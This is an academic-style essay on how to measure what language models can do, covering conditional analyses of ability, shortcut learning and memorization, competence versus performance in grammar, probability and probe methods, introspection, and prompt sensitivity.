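Requiring reliability rules out the random number, which will be right only about once in eleven tries. The instruction to output 57 is harder to rule out, because Harding and Sharadin count any procedure that turns a question into an input as a prompting strategy. A tester could therefore work out every sum beforehand and put the answer in the prompt, writing "output 57" before 23 + 34 and "output 91" before 48 + 43. Any model that can copy a number would then answer every question correctly, and the orthodox analysis would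 count it as able to add.

Harding and Sharadin also add a requirement of non-coincidence, which is that an account of ability should explain why accidental successes are not evidence of ability and give evaluators a way to identify them. To meet this requirement, they borrow an old idea from philosophy, that people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. In their conditional analysis, a model is able to add if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably the correct sum whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at adding. For convenience, they describe such a model as "trying" to add, without claiming that it has intentions.

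To find out whether a model is trying to add, the tester changes the input in two ways:

- A relevant change alters the question itself. When 24 replaces 23, the output should change.
- An irrelevant change alters only the wording. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should get the same output as before.

A model that follows the instruction to output 57 fails on the relevant change, because it still returns 57 when the sum is 24 + 34. A model that follows the instruction to pick a random number will probably fail on the irrelevant change. The tester can also check for copying directly by changing the instruction to "output 61" and seeing whether the reply becomes 61.

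An incorrect output can still pass the test of whether a model is attempting the task. A model that answers 56 to 23 + 34, however the tester words the question, and 57 to 24 + 34 is trying to add and getting it wrong. The test would be useless if only correct outputs could pass, because a tester could then dismiss every wrong answer as a non-attempt and the model would always get a perfect score.

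A model could also pass by multiplying instead of adding. Given 23 and 34, it would answer 782, keep that answer when the tester reworded the question, and change it when 24 replaced 23. To tell the two operations apart, the tester could use 22 and 35, which have the same sum as 23 and 34 but a product of 770. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers must look for changes on which rival explanations predict different outputs. They also accept that behaviour can never rule out every rival, and that some cases will require looking inside the model.

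Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, ran this test on BERT and RoBERTa, two small models from before chatbots became common, but changed the models' internal state instead of their input. The models filled gaps in sentences such as "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where "device" is a correct answer. Davies and colleagues altered the models' internal representation of the relation between a thing and its kind, and separately their representations of 13 other relations, such as part and whole. Only the first relation is relevant to the task, so a competent model's answer should depend on it and not on the others.

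### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In a well-known 2019 study, McCoy and colleagues also showed that BERT could succeed at a task without the ability it was meant to test. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored well on the standard benchmarks, but three simple rules could explain most of its success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes one of them, the lexical overlap heuristic, by which a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By that rule, "The lawyer thanked the judge" implies "The judge thanked the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues wrote examples on which the rules give the wrong answer, and BERT did worse on them. Harding and Sharadin compare this to Kevin telling forged vases from real ones by their condition, in a room where all the forgeries happen to be worn.

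Kevin could also succeed because he had already seen all the vases with their labels. Language models train on so much text that it may include the test. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 finding by Kıcıman and colleagues that GPT-4 had largely memorized the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a dataset for testing causal reasoning. Researchers can check for memorization by showing a model part of an item and seeing whether it completes the rest, or by testing it on new items. But it is unclear how much they must reword an old item before it counts as new, and companies often keep their training data private.

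Whether a shortcut counts against an ability depends on where the shortcut stops working. If Kevin had memorized every Ming vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has seen can safely employ him, even if he could not judge any others. Similarly, a model that has memorized its answers may have an ability in one deployment that it lacks in general.

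*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) looked for shortcuts in how models interpret nested sentences. Deeply nested sentences are rare in training text, so they leave little to memorize. The study asked 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six embedded clauses, half of them plausible and half implausible. In a plausible sentence like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader can work out who chased whom from the grammar or guess it from knowing about dogs. Only the grammar helps with an implausible one like "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

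The models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from late 2024 or 2025. Without extended reasoning, their accuracy fell from about 80% at nesting depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. Plausibility made little difference at depths 1 and 2, but from depth 3 the models did better on the plausible sentences, by an average of over nine percentage points at depth 6. This suggests that the models used the grammar for shallow sentences and relied more on plausibility as the nesting deepened. Some of the gap may come from the stranger wording of the implausible sentences, such as "trumpeted at echolocated". On questions about the consequences of an action, plausibility lowered accuracy.

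### The full protocol, with invented numbers

Harding and Sharadin turn their analysis into a procedure. The evaluator writes many questions and runs the model on them under several sets of background conditions. The evaluator then uses a test chosen in advance to discard outputs that are not attempts at the task. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

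Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 sums of two-digit numbers under four sets of conditions, having decided beforehand that 90% counts as reliable.

| Conditions | Correct outputs, of 200 | Attempts | Correct attempts | Success rate when trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 110 (55%) | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Worked examples first | 176 (88%) | 190 | 175 | 92% |
| "Answer only if certain" | 30 (15%) | 30 | 30 | 100% |
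| Correct sum inserted in the prompt | 200 (100%) | 4 | 4 | 100% |

With the plain question, 80 of the 200 outputs are not attempts. Perhaps the model explained how addition works instead of doing it, and the right number appeared in two of these explanations by chance. The overall score combines how often the model tried with how well it did in each case:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.025 = 0.55

Discarding the non-attempts raises the score from 55% to 90%, which is just enough for the evaluator to say that the model can add. The worked examples raise the overall score by 33 percentage points but the success rate among attempts by only two, so they mainly get the model to attempt the task. Harding and Sharadin interpret worked examples this way, but they think that prompts for step-by-step reasoning make attempts more likely to succeed.

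Someone who uses the plain question will still get a wrong answer, or none, 45% of the time, so Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often a model tries as well as how often it succeeds.

When the prompt contains the correct sum, the model's perfect score is very little evidence that it can add. In 196 cases its output changed when the evaluator changed the inserted number, so the model was copying. That leaves four attempts, and a model that added correctly half the time would get all four right in one run out of sixteen. With the instruction to answer only if certain, 30 correct answers out of 30 are unlikely to be luck. But if the model attempted only sums without carrying, such as 21 + 34, its success would not be evidence that it can do sums that require carrying, such as 48 + 43. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries to answer only a narrow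 range of questions.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis runs into trouble if a model never tries. They imagine a model further trained so effectively that no prompt can make it attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have raised the same problem about people, and one solution is to require that some suitable action be practically available. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as the action, which would make availability a matter of degree. An output with a probability of one in a million is hardly available to someone who asks once, but someone who can ask ten million times should expect to see it about ten times.

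The analysis also affects comparisons between models. Using the same prompt for two models may handicap one of them if they respond to it differently. Harding and Sharadin would look for the conditions that suit each model best. They would also check that each model passes the test for trying, in order to exclude prompts that give away the answer.

### Where does the model end?

Before evaluators can say what a model can do, they must decide what counts as part of it. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the sampling method, any hidden instructions from the company, the content filters and the tools. They admit that this choice is largely a convention and suggest, as a rule of thumb, that whatever stays the same in every evaluation can count as part of the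 model.

Whether a model has a capability can depend on where we draw the boundary of the system being tested. Suppose a model's weights can produce instructions for something dangerous, but a perfect filter blocks them every time. The weights have the capability, but the system with the filter does not. A company that keeps the weights private can reasonably rely on a test of the whole system. If it releases the weights publicly, users can run them without the filter, so the relevant test is of the weights alone.

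Tools create the opposite problem. Suppose a model gets 5% of twenty-digit multiplications right by itself and 99% with a calculator program. If the calculator is only a background condition, then the model reliably multiplies such numbers under some conditions, and its outputs respond to the right changes. That would mean the weights can do twenty-digit multiplication, which seems wrong. It is more natural to say that the weights can operate a calculator and that the combined system can multiply. Harding and Sharadin allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts, creates a new model. But a calculator is a simple tool, so their exception doesn't clearly cover it. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by stating exactly which combination of model and tools was tested.

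The same question arises when many systems work together. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) adopts Harding and Sharadin's three requirements for evaluating robots and other artificial systems. It points out that tests of individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do, and recommends leaving open at the start whether to evaluate the individual or the group.

### Katzir's objection

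The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the idea that a language model could know more than it shows. His paper *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023) replies to Steven Piantadosi's proposal that such models are serious theories of how people know language. Katzir accepts Miller and Chomsky's account of why people misread nested sentences, but holds that language models have no comparable gap between knowledge and use. He writes of the models that "their behavior directly reflects their competence", so in his view a failure always means faulty knowledge.

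Katzir illustrates this with "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". When he asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse and the cat did, it replied that the sentence was too ambiguous to tell, and it gave the same reply when he asked it to think a bit longer. He used this older model because GPT-4 generally understood such sentences, and he offers the exchange as an illustration, not as proof. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which Katzir co-wrote, repeats the argument in a version from January 2026. Katzir and his co-authors see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle centre-embedding or agreement.

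Part of the objection concerns how the models work. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) take Katzir to mean that the weights, the architecture and the preceding text completely determine the probabilities for the next word, which a model always computes. Nothing like tiredness can interfere. But a deterministic system can still have rules that its failures conceal. Miller and Chomsky's calculator with too little working space is deterministic, yet it can do large sums once it has more space. The question is whether extra resources help language models in the same way.

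Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, provide the most direct evidence that a model can have a capability it did not show. They asked 31 models simple questions about difficult sentences, and varied how much some of the models reasoned before answering. Some were garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret at first. For example, after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the models were asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" The correct answer is no. GPT-5 answered 32% of questions about this type of sentence correctly at its low reasoning setting and 87% at its high setting. On the other three types of garden-path sentence, its accuracy rose by 29 to 47 percentage points.

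GPT-5 already got 98% of double-nested sentences right, so it had little room to improve, but reasoning helped some weaker models. It raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 25% to 86%, and that of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by 33 points. These results contradict the claim that more time makes no difference to centre-embedding. However, the smallest Qwen model did 27 points worse on nested sentences when it reasoned first, much as extra time doesn't help a reader who doesn't know the rule. GPT-3.5's second reply to Katzir is weak evidence in any case, because asking a model to think longer doesn't ensure that it does, and GPT-3.5 again answered without working through the sentence.

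A defender of Katzir can reply that the reasoning text becomes part of the input, so each word still reflects the model's competence exactly, and the model does better because the input is more helpful. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a case where this reply doesn't apply. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it produces a word. It was asked to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the input were the same throughout. This is one example from an unusual type of model, but it shows that a language model's failure can come from too little computation.

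Millière and Rathkopf also describe small networks trained to do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can already contain a general method for adding while memorized answers still interfere with its results on new sums. The network then fails even though nothing outside it has gone wrong. Hu and Levy instead propose that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in how it responds to prompts.

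Katzir further claimed that a model's agreement errors, unlike a person's, "will not be corrected". In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prompted many of them to correct it. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the average rate of such failures across 14 open models was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The word signals a possible error without identifying it, so the model has to supply the correction. But Tsui's tests included errors in mathematics and facts, and they do not show whether models can correct agreement errors in the same way. It would also help to know how often "Wait" leads a model to change an answer that was already right.

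These replies weaken Katzir's general claim about competence more than his case against Piantadosi. Even if a model has a gap between competence and performance, its failures may have different causes from a person's. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 averaged 47% on Amouyal and colleagues' garden-path sentences but 94% on their other structures, including double nesting. People scored 26% and 32% respectively, although they saw each sentence one word at a time and could not reread it. A model that easily handles structures that overload human memory does not explain why people find them difficult.

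The objection also leaves anyone who says that a model failed despite having an ability with the burden of finding conditions that remove the failure without supplying the answer or teaching the skill. Until someone does this for GPT-3.5 and the singing mouse, Katzir's explanation that the model lacked the knowledge is at least as good as any other. Proving that an ability is absent is harder, because on both the orthodox and the conditional analysis, one suitable set of conditions is enough for a model to have an ability, and an evaluator can't try every set.

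## Does asking a model measure what it knows?

Katzir tested what a chatbot knew about nested clauses by asking it a question. Researchers who study grammar in language models also compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences, or look for a difference in its activations as it processes them. The three methods often give different results for the same model, and researchers disagree about which comes closest to measuring its competence.

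### One pair, three measurements

Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* uses the minimal pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Only the first is grammatical, because "every child" is singular.

A sentence's string probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Testers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead, which ranks sentences in the same order and avoids very small numbers. Suppose a model produces the following natural logarithms (the numbers are invented):

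| Word | With "has" | With "have" |
|---|---|---|
| Every | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| child | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| has / have | −3.0 | −7.0 |
| studied | −6.5 | −5.5 |
| Whole sentence | −20.0 | −23.0 |

Both sentences are very improbable, as almost any particular sentence is. But the totals differ by 3, so the model assigns the grammatical sentence about 20 times the probability of the other (e³ ≈ 20) and gets this pair right.

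Now suppose the tester shows the same model each sentence separately and asks whether it is good English. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the sentence with "has" and 0.7 for the one with "have", so it will usually accept both, including the ungrammatical one. The lower probability shows that the model distinguishes the two sentences, but a tester who records only the answers will miss this.

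The tester can also show both sentences at once, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better. With the grammatical sentence first, suppose the log probabilities are −0.9 for "1" and −0.6 for "2", so the model picks the wrong sentence. When the tester swaps the sentences, the log probabilities are −1.2 for "1" and −0.4 for "2". The model picks "2" again, and this time it is right. Averaging its preference for the grammatical sentence over both orders gives

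½ × [(−0.9 + 0.6) + (−0.4 + 1.2)] = 0.25

This is a slight preference for the grammatical sentence, which the model's bias toward the number 2 hid when the sentences were in the first order. One model with fixed weights could produce all of these results.

Researchers read the activations with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of a sentence from these numbers. One of the simplest kinds is the mass-mean probe. The researcher runs the model on many sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one to get a direction, θ. If x is the activations for a new sentence minus the overall average, the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical when θ · x is positive.

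A real model has thousands of activations per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the group averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), then θ = (4, 2). Suppose the sentence with "has" produces (1, −1) and the one with "have" produces (−1, 1). The probe's scores are 4 − 2 = 2 and −4 + 2 = −2, so it classifies both correctly.

### What Hu and Levy found

Hu and Levy compared the first two methods on three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge sentences one at a time, and choose the better sentence of a pair. The last two tasks tested grammar, using 735 minimal pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP. For each task, Hu and Levy measured the probabilities directly and tried three ways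 of asking.

The direct measurement almost always did at least as well as the prompts, though less consistently on the plausibility task. Every model that did better than chance when judging sentences separately did better still when it was given both sentences in a pair. The answers agreed less with the probabilities as the questions moved further from simple word prediction.

Hu and Levy attribute the gap to the extra demands of answering a question. The model has to distinguish the two sentences, understand what the tester means by a good sentence, and report the result. They call this a metalinguistic judgment, meaning a judgment about language rather than a use of it. A model could have learned every rule of English agreement and still fail because the word "grammatical" never appeared in its training data.

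This is why they place competence in the probabilities and performance in the answers to prompts, if models have such a distinction at all. The proposal would answer Katzir, because a model could then give a wrong reply and still have the right knowledge. But the division is still a choice, since both measurements come from predicting the next token and differ in what the tester puts before that token. It is easier to accept the practical conclusion that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that the model lacks the rule.

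### The dispute over eighty sentences

That conclusion bears on an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight phenomena, including agreement, nested clauses and the order of adjectives. They presented each sentence to each model ten times, which produced 2,400 judgments.

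The models were right about whether a sentence was grammatical between 56% and 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also answered yes too often. Text-davinci-003 answered yes 89% of the time, which works out to it being right on about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about one in six of the ungrammatical ones. When the models were asked about the same sentence ten times, nearly two of the ten answers, on average, differed from the majority.

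Dentella and colleagues argued that a system that never tires or gets distracted should be at least as consistent as a person. They gave 80 native speakers the same sentences they had given the models, and the speakers' responses differed sharply from the models'. They concluded that the models of the time did not qualify as theories of human language.

The inconsistency is weaker evidence than it looks because Dentella and colleagues left the models on their default settings, and a model that samples its answers will vary them even if nothing in the model changes. Sampling doesn't explain the low accuracy as easily, since it doesn't produce a bias towards yes by itself.

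Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, returned to the same 80 sentences. They paired each one with a sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. By this measure, the models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre-embedding, where the human participants had also done slightly worse than chance, at 47%. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people had accepted it. Relative surprisal, which falls as relative probability rises, correlated with acceptance at −0.74 and −0.67 for the two versions of GPT-3.

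They also questioned the answer key. It counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted the sentence. It also counted "themselves" as an error when it refers to one person, though this usage is normal for many English speakers. People who disagree with the key on these points may speak a different variety of English.

Finally, Hu and colleagues noticed that people had chosen between two keys, C for correct and N for not correct, while the models could answer in any form. They gave four models the same instructions as the people. The bias towards yes disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. The two GPT-3 models still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people, even when graded by the disputed answer key.

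In *Reply to Hu et al.* (2024), the original team, Leivada, Günther and Dentella, objected to the comparison of probabilities. They said it did not compare "apples with apples", because people had judged each sentence alone, while the models got credit for ranking a grammatical sentence above its ungrammatical partner. In another article that year, they added that needing such comparisons "already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans". They argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

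They are right that ranking two sentences is easier than judging one. A model could pass every comparison and still be useless for checking an essay, where sentences don't come in pairs. But Dentella and colleagues had drawn a conclusion about what the models knew, and the near-perfect rankings are very hard to explain if the models had learned nothing about the rules in question. The results from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also counter the objection directly, since those models judged single sentences under the instructions that people received. This defense does not extend to the two GPT-3 models, whose answers remained poor.

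### Is a probable sentence a grammatical one?

The demand for a cutoff raises an older problem, which is that a grammatical sentence can be improbable. Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although hardly anyone would have had reason to say it. A sentence's probability also depends on its length, how common its words are and whether it describes anything likely to happen. Katzir calls the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models. He and Danny Fox argued in 2024 that every good theory of human language separates correctness from likelihood, and competence from performance, and that a language model therefore doesn't count as a scientific theory of language.

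Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, objects to this last step because usage-based grammarians also reject the distinction between competence and performance, and nobody denies that they have theories. He thinks Fox and Katzir could at most have said that such a theory would be wrong. He still holds that a trained network contains no theory of language, just as a perfect copy of a brain would contain none. Neither position settles whether probabilities can be evidence of what a model has learned, and Fox and Katzir accept that they sometimes can.

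Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain when they can. They treat a sentence as the result of two things, a message that someone wants to express and the success or failure of putting it into grammatical form. Write P(m) for the probability of the message and ε for the small probability of an error. Under some simplifying assumptions, the two members of a minimal pair have these log probabilities:

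- Grammatical sentence: log P(m)
- Ungrammatical sentence: log P(m) + log ε + log A

A is roughly constant, and allows for the many errors a speaker could have made and for nearby messages that could have led to the same faulty sentence. Subtracting one line from the other cancels log P(m), so the difference depends on the error and hardly at all on how likely the message was. In the invented example about the child, the difference due to the error is 3 units.

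The subtraction fails if the messages differ. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". People write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. If the message about Cordelia is 1,000 times less probable, that lowers her sentence's log probability by 6.9 units. If the error in the other sentence lowers its log probability by only 3 units, the ungrammatical sentence will be ahead by 3.9, even in a model that has learned the rule for "herself". In a real case, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people write mostly about one moon.

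This also explains why no cutoff on raw probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, whatever the model has learned about grammar. If a model gives an ungrammatical sentence some probability p above zero, at most 1/p sentences can be at least that probable, because the probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because there is no longest one, so infinitely many of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical sentence.

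Adjusting for length and word frequency helps a little. Hu and colleagues tried five scoring formulas on GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta. They pooled thousands of English sentences and measured how often a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one. The best formula reached at most 75%, where chance is 50%. The same models got about 80% of comparisons right when the sentences came in matched pairs.

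That 80% means failure on one pair in five. Some of these pairs may be badly matched, since an automatic method wrote many of them, but the theory gives no way to tell which failures come from bad pairs and which from missing knowledge. Its other predictions mostly held on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message, and the correlation weakened as the meanings differed more. The difference between the two sentences' probabilities also correlated with the difference in people's ratings. In English this second correlation was stronger when the meanings were closer, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern.

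Even a well-matched pair can mislead by itself. A model might prefer "Every child has studied" only because "has" often follows "child", or because it favours "has" in general. A model that favours "has" in general will fail a second pair in which the rule requires the other verb, such as "All the children have studied" and "All the children has studied". Inserting a phrase, as in "Every child in the schools has studied", tests whether the model matches the verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. These are relevant changes in Harding and Sharadin's sense. Collections such as BLiMP contain a thousand pairs for each kind of sentence so that no single pair determines the result.

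### Reading the activations

Another response to the problem is to examine the model's activations instead of relying on its output. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested six models with about seven or eight billion parameters, in base and chat versions, using prompts, output probabilities and probes of the activations. On syntax, probes scored 97% and prompting scored 56%, and the probabilities fell in between. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers to questions about form but hardly changed what the probes found. The researchers concluded that activations reveal competence and that even probabilities partly measure performance.

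One danger is that a probe can learn the answers by itself. To check for this, He and colleagues gave each sentence a random set of numbers instead of its real activations and trained a probe on those. They then multiplied the real probe's score by a correction:

corrected score = raw score × [1 + (0.5 − random score) / 0.5]

If the probe scores 0.5 on random numbers, the correction factor is 1 and the raw score doesn't change. If it scores 0.6, the factor is 0.8, so a raw score of 0.95 falls to 0.76. If it does worse than chance on random numbers, the formula can raise the score, sometimes above 100%, so the 97% is not quite a percentage of correct answers.

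The comparison between methods is also unequal. The probe learned from labelled examples of the kinds of sentence it later classified, whereas the models received no labelled examples before researchers asked them questions or measured their probabilities. Some of the probe's advantage may come from this training. A good way to test this would be to train the probe on one set of grammatical rules and test it on others.

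In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used mass-mean probes to look for a representation of grammaticality in 25 open models. They built each probe from sentences in linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 kinds of contrast in BLiMP. The probe worked on 94% of the contrasts for the largest model, Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters), and on 13% for the smallest (14 million parameters). Most of the models thus seem to have something like a general direction for grammaticality that is not tied to any one rule.

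Li and Kim also tested whether their probes were detecting likelihood rather than grammaticality. They built new probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to give the wrong answers. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Probes built from plausible sentences lost only about one point on average when applied to implausible ones. This is good evidence against the claim that statistical learners cannot separate grammaticality from likelihood, since the two can be distinguished inside the models even though they are mixed in the output.

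The separation is real but not sharp. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful if it beat one trained on shuffled labels by at least five points and the difference was statistically significant. In the five strongest models, successful probes classified about 67% of English sentences correctly. Such a probe judges one sentence at a time, as a person does, so it provides the kind of cutoff Leivada and her colleagues asked for, though a poor one. Comparing the probabilities of matched pairs usually gave better results than these probes, whereas He and colleagues found the reverse. Which method works better evidently depends on how the researchers build the probe.

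A further objection to treating activations as competence is that a network may not use the information a researcher can read from it. Li and Kim accept that grammatical information in the activations need not affect a model's probabilities, and they have not shown that the direction they found influences anything the model writes. To show that, someone would have to change the activations along this direction and see whether the model began to produce or prefer ungrammatical sentences. Davies and colleagues came closer to such a test when they altered a representation in BERT and observed its answers. Until such tests succeed, finding grammar with a probe in a model whose outputs don't reflect it is weak evidence that the model could ever use that grammar.

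### Can a model report on its own grammar?

Linguists ask people about sentences because they assume the answers draw on the same knowledge people use when they speak. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this assumption on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference in about 1,000 minimal pairs, both from its probabilities and from its answers to eight prompts.

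Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they made different mistakes. Agreement between them was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strength of a model's preference under one method was also a poor predictor of its strength under the other.

A low level of agreement doesn't rule out introspection, because a model's answers might still predict its own probabilities better than those of other models. Song and colleagues tested for this. Their strictest test compared models with near twins, which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model has special access to its own workings, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than its twin's, but they did not. Answers fitted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than this similarity would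 predict. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result.

Binder and colleagues had earlier reported in *Looking Inward* (2024) that models can learn to introspect. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and found that each predicted itself better than another model could, even when the other had been trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues reply that the two models may have differed in other ways that made one harder for the other to predict. The studies also tested different things, since Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. And the ability Binder and colleagues found was narrow. It failed when the models had to predict a long response, and models predicted whether a user's hints would sway them no better than other models did.

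One result from Song and colleagues is hard to reconcile with Hu and Levy's proposal. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, as Hu and Levy would expect, but larger models did better when asked. If competence consists of what the probabilities contain, the larger models performed beyond their competence. It makes more sense to say that they answered using something else they had learned, perhaps from the many grammar books and language lessons in their training text. Similarly, a person can know a rule from school that has little effect on how they speak. Song and colleagues conclude that this explicit knowledge is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses in writing, so neither measurement can replace the other.

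Outside evaluators of many of the most widely used models have only the models' answers to go on. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the option of obtaining the probability of any chosen token from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues studied only open models because most commercial ones do not provide the numbers they needed. Activations are even less accessible, since reading them normally requires the weights. The improvement in larger models suggests that their answers may now be quite accurate, but nobody outside the company can compare them with the probabilities. Outside evaluators can still ask the same question in different words and see whether the answer changes.

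## How much does a score depend on the wording and format of the prompt?

A model's score can change a lot when testers reword or reformat a question, even though the correct answer stays the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. In a 2023 experiment, removing two colons from the prompt raised a model's accuracy on a task from 4% to 83%. Some of these effects come from how researchers score the answers, but current models still show others.

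### What testers change

Most benchmarks put every question into a template, a fixed text with a gap for the question. Testers can change several things about it:

- Layout. "Passage:" may become "PASSAGE:", or a space may replace a line break.
- Answer options. The labels A and B may become 1 and 2, or the options may appear in a different order.
- Wording. "Write a word that omits the letter e" may become "Write a word that lacks the letter e".
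- Worked examples. The tester may choose different ones or put them in a different order.

In Harding and Sharadin's terms these are irrelevant changes, so a model that can do the task should give the same answers as before.

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the spread, which is the accuracy under the best template minus the accuracy under the worst. Researchers also report the standard deviation across templates, or check whether several models keep the same ranking when the template changes. All of these measures use average scores, so they miss changes in individual answers that cancel out, as GPT-5-mini's nearly did in Jiang and Zhai's experiment.

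### Two early studies

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied layout alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules to generate formats that differed only in separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, and kept the worked examples the same. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random formats on open models, including Meta's Llama 2. The median spread in scores across formats was 7.5 percentage points, and on several tasks the spread was over 70.

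Chance explains part of that median. If a model's true accuracy were 50% in every format and it answered 1,000 questions in each, the best and worst of ten scores would still differ by up to about five points on average, which is too little to explain a spread of 70 points.

The spread also depends on how many formats the tester tries. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. They searched 320 formats for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using a method that asks most of its questions in the formats that look best or worst so far. The median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

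Changing the prompt format can change which model looks better. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for each task and removed the incorrect paraphrases, which left roughly 200 per task on two of their three benchmarks. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million answers. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction to write a word without a certain letter raised the accuracy of one Google model, Flan-T5-XL, from 19% to 81%, but lowered that of a smaller model in the same family from 54% to 12%. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

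Some of the low scores are too low to reflect ignorance. GPT-3.5 scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would score about 50%, so in the 4% case the model either consistently chose the wrong word or gave answers that the scoring program did not recognize.

### Is the scoring at fault?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. If the answer key has "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", a program that counts matching words gives it half marks. The model will then score higher with a template that encourages digits than with one that encourages words, although its knowledge is the same in both cases.

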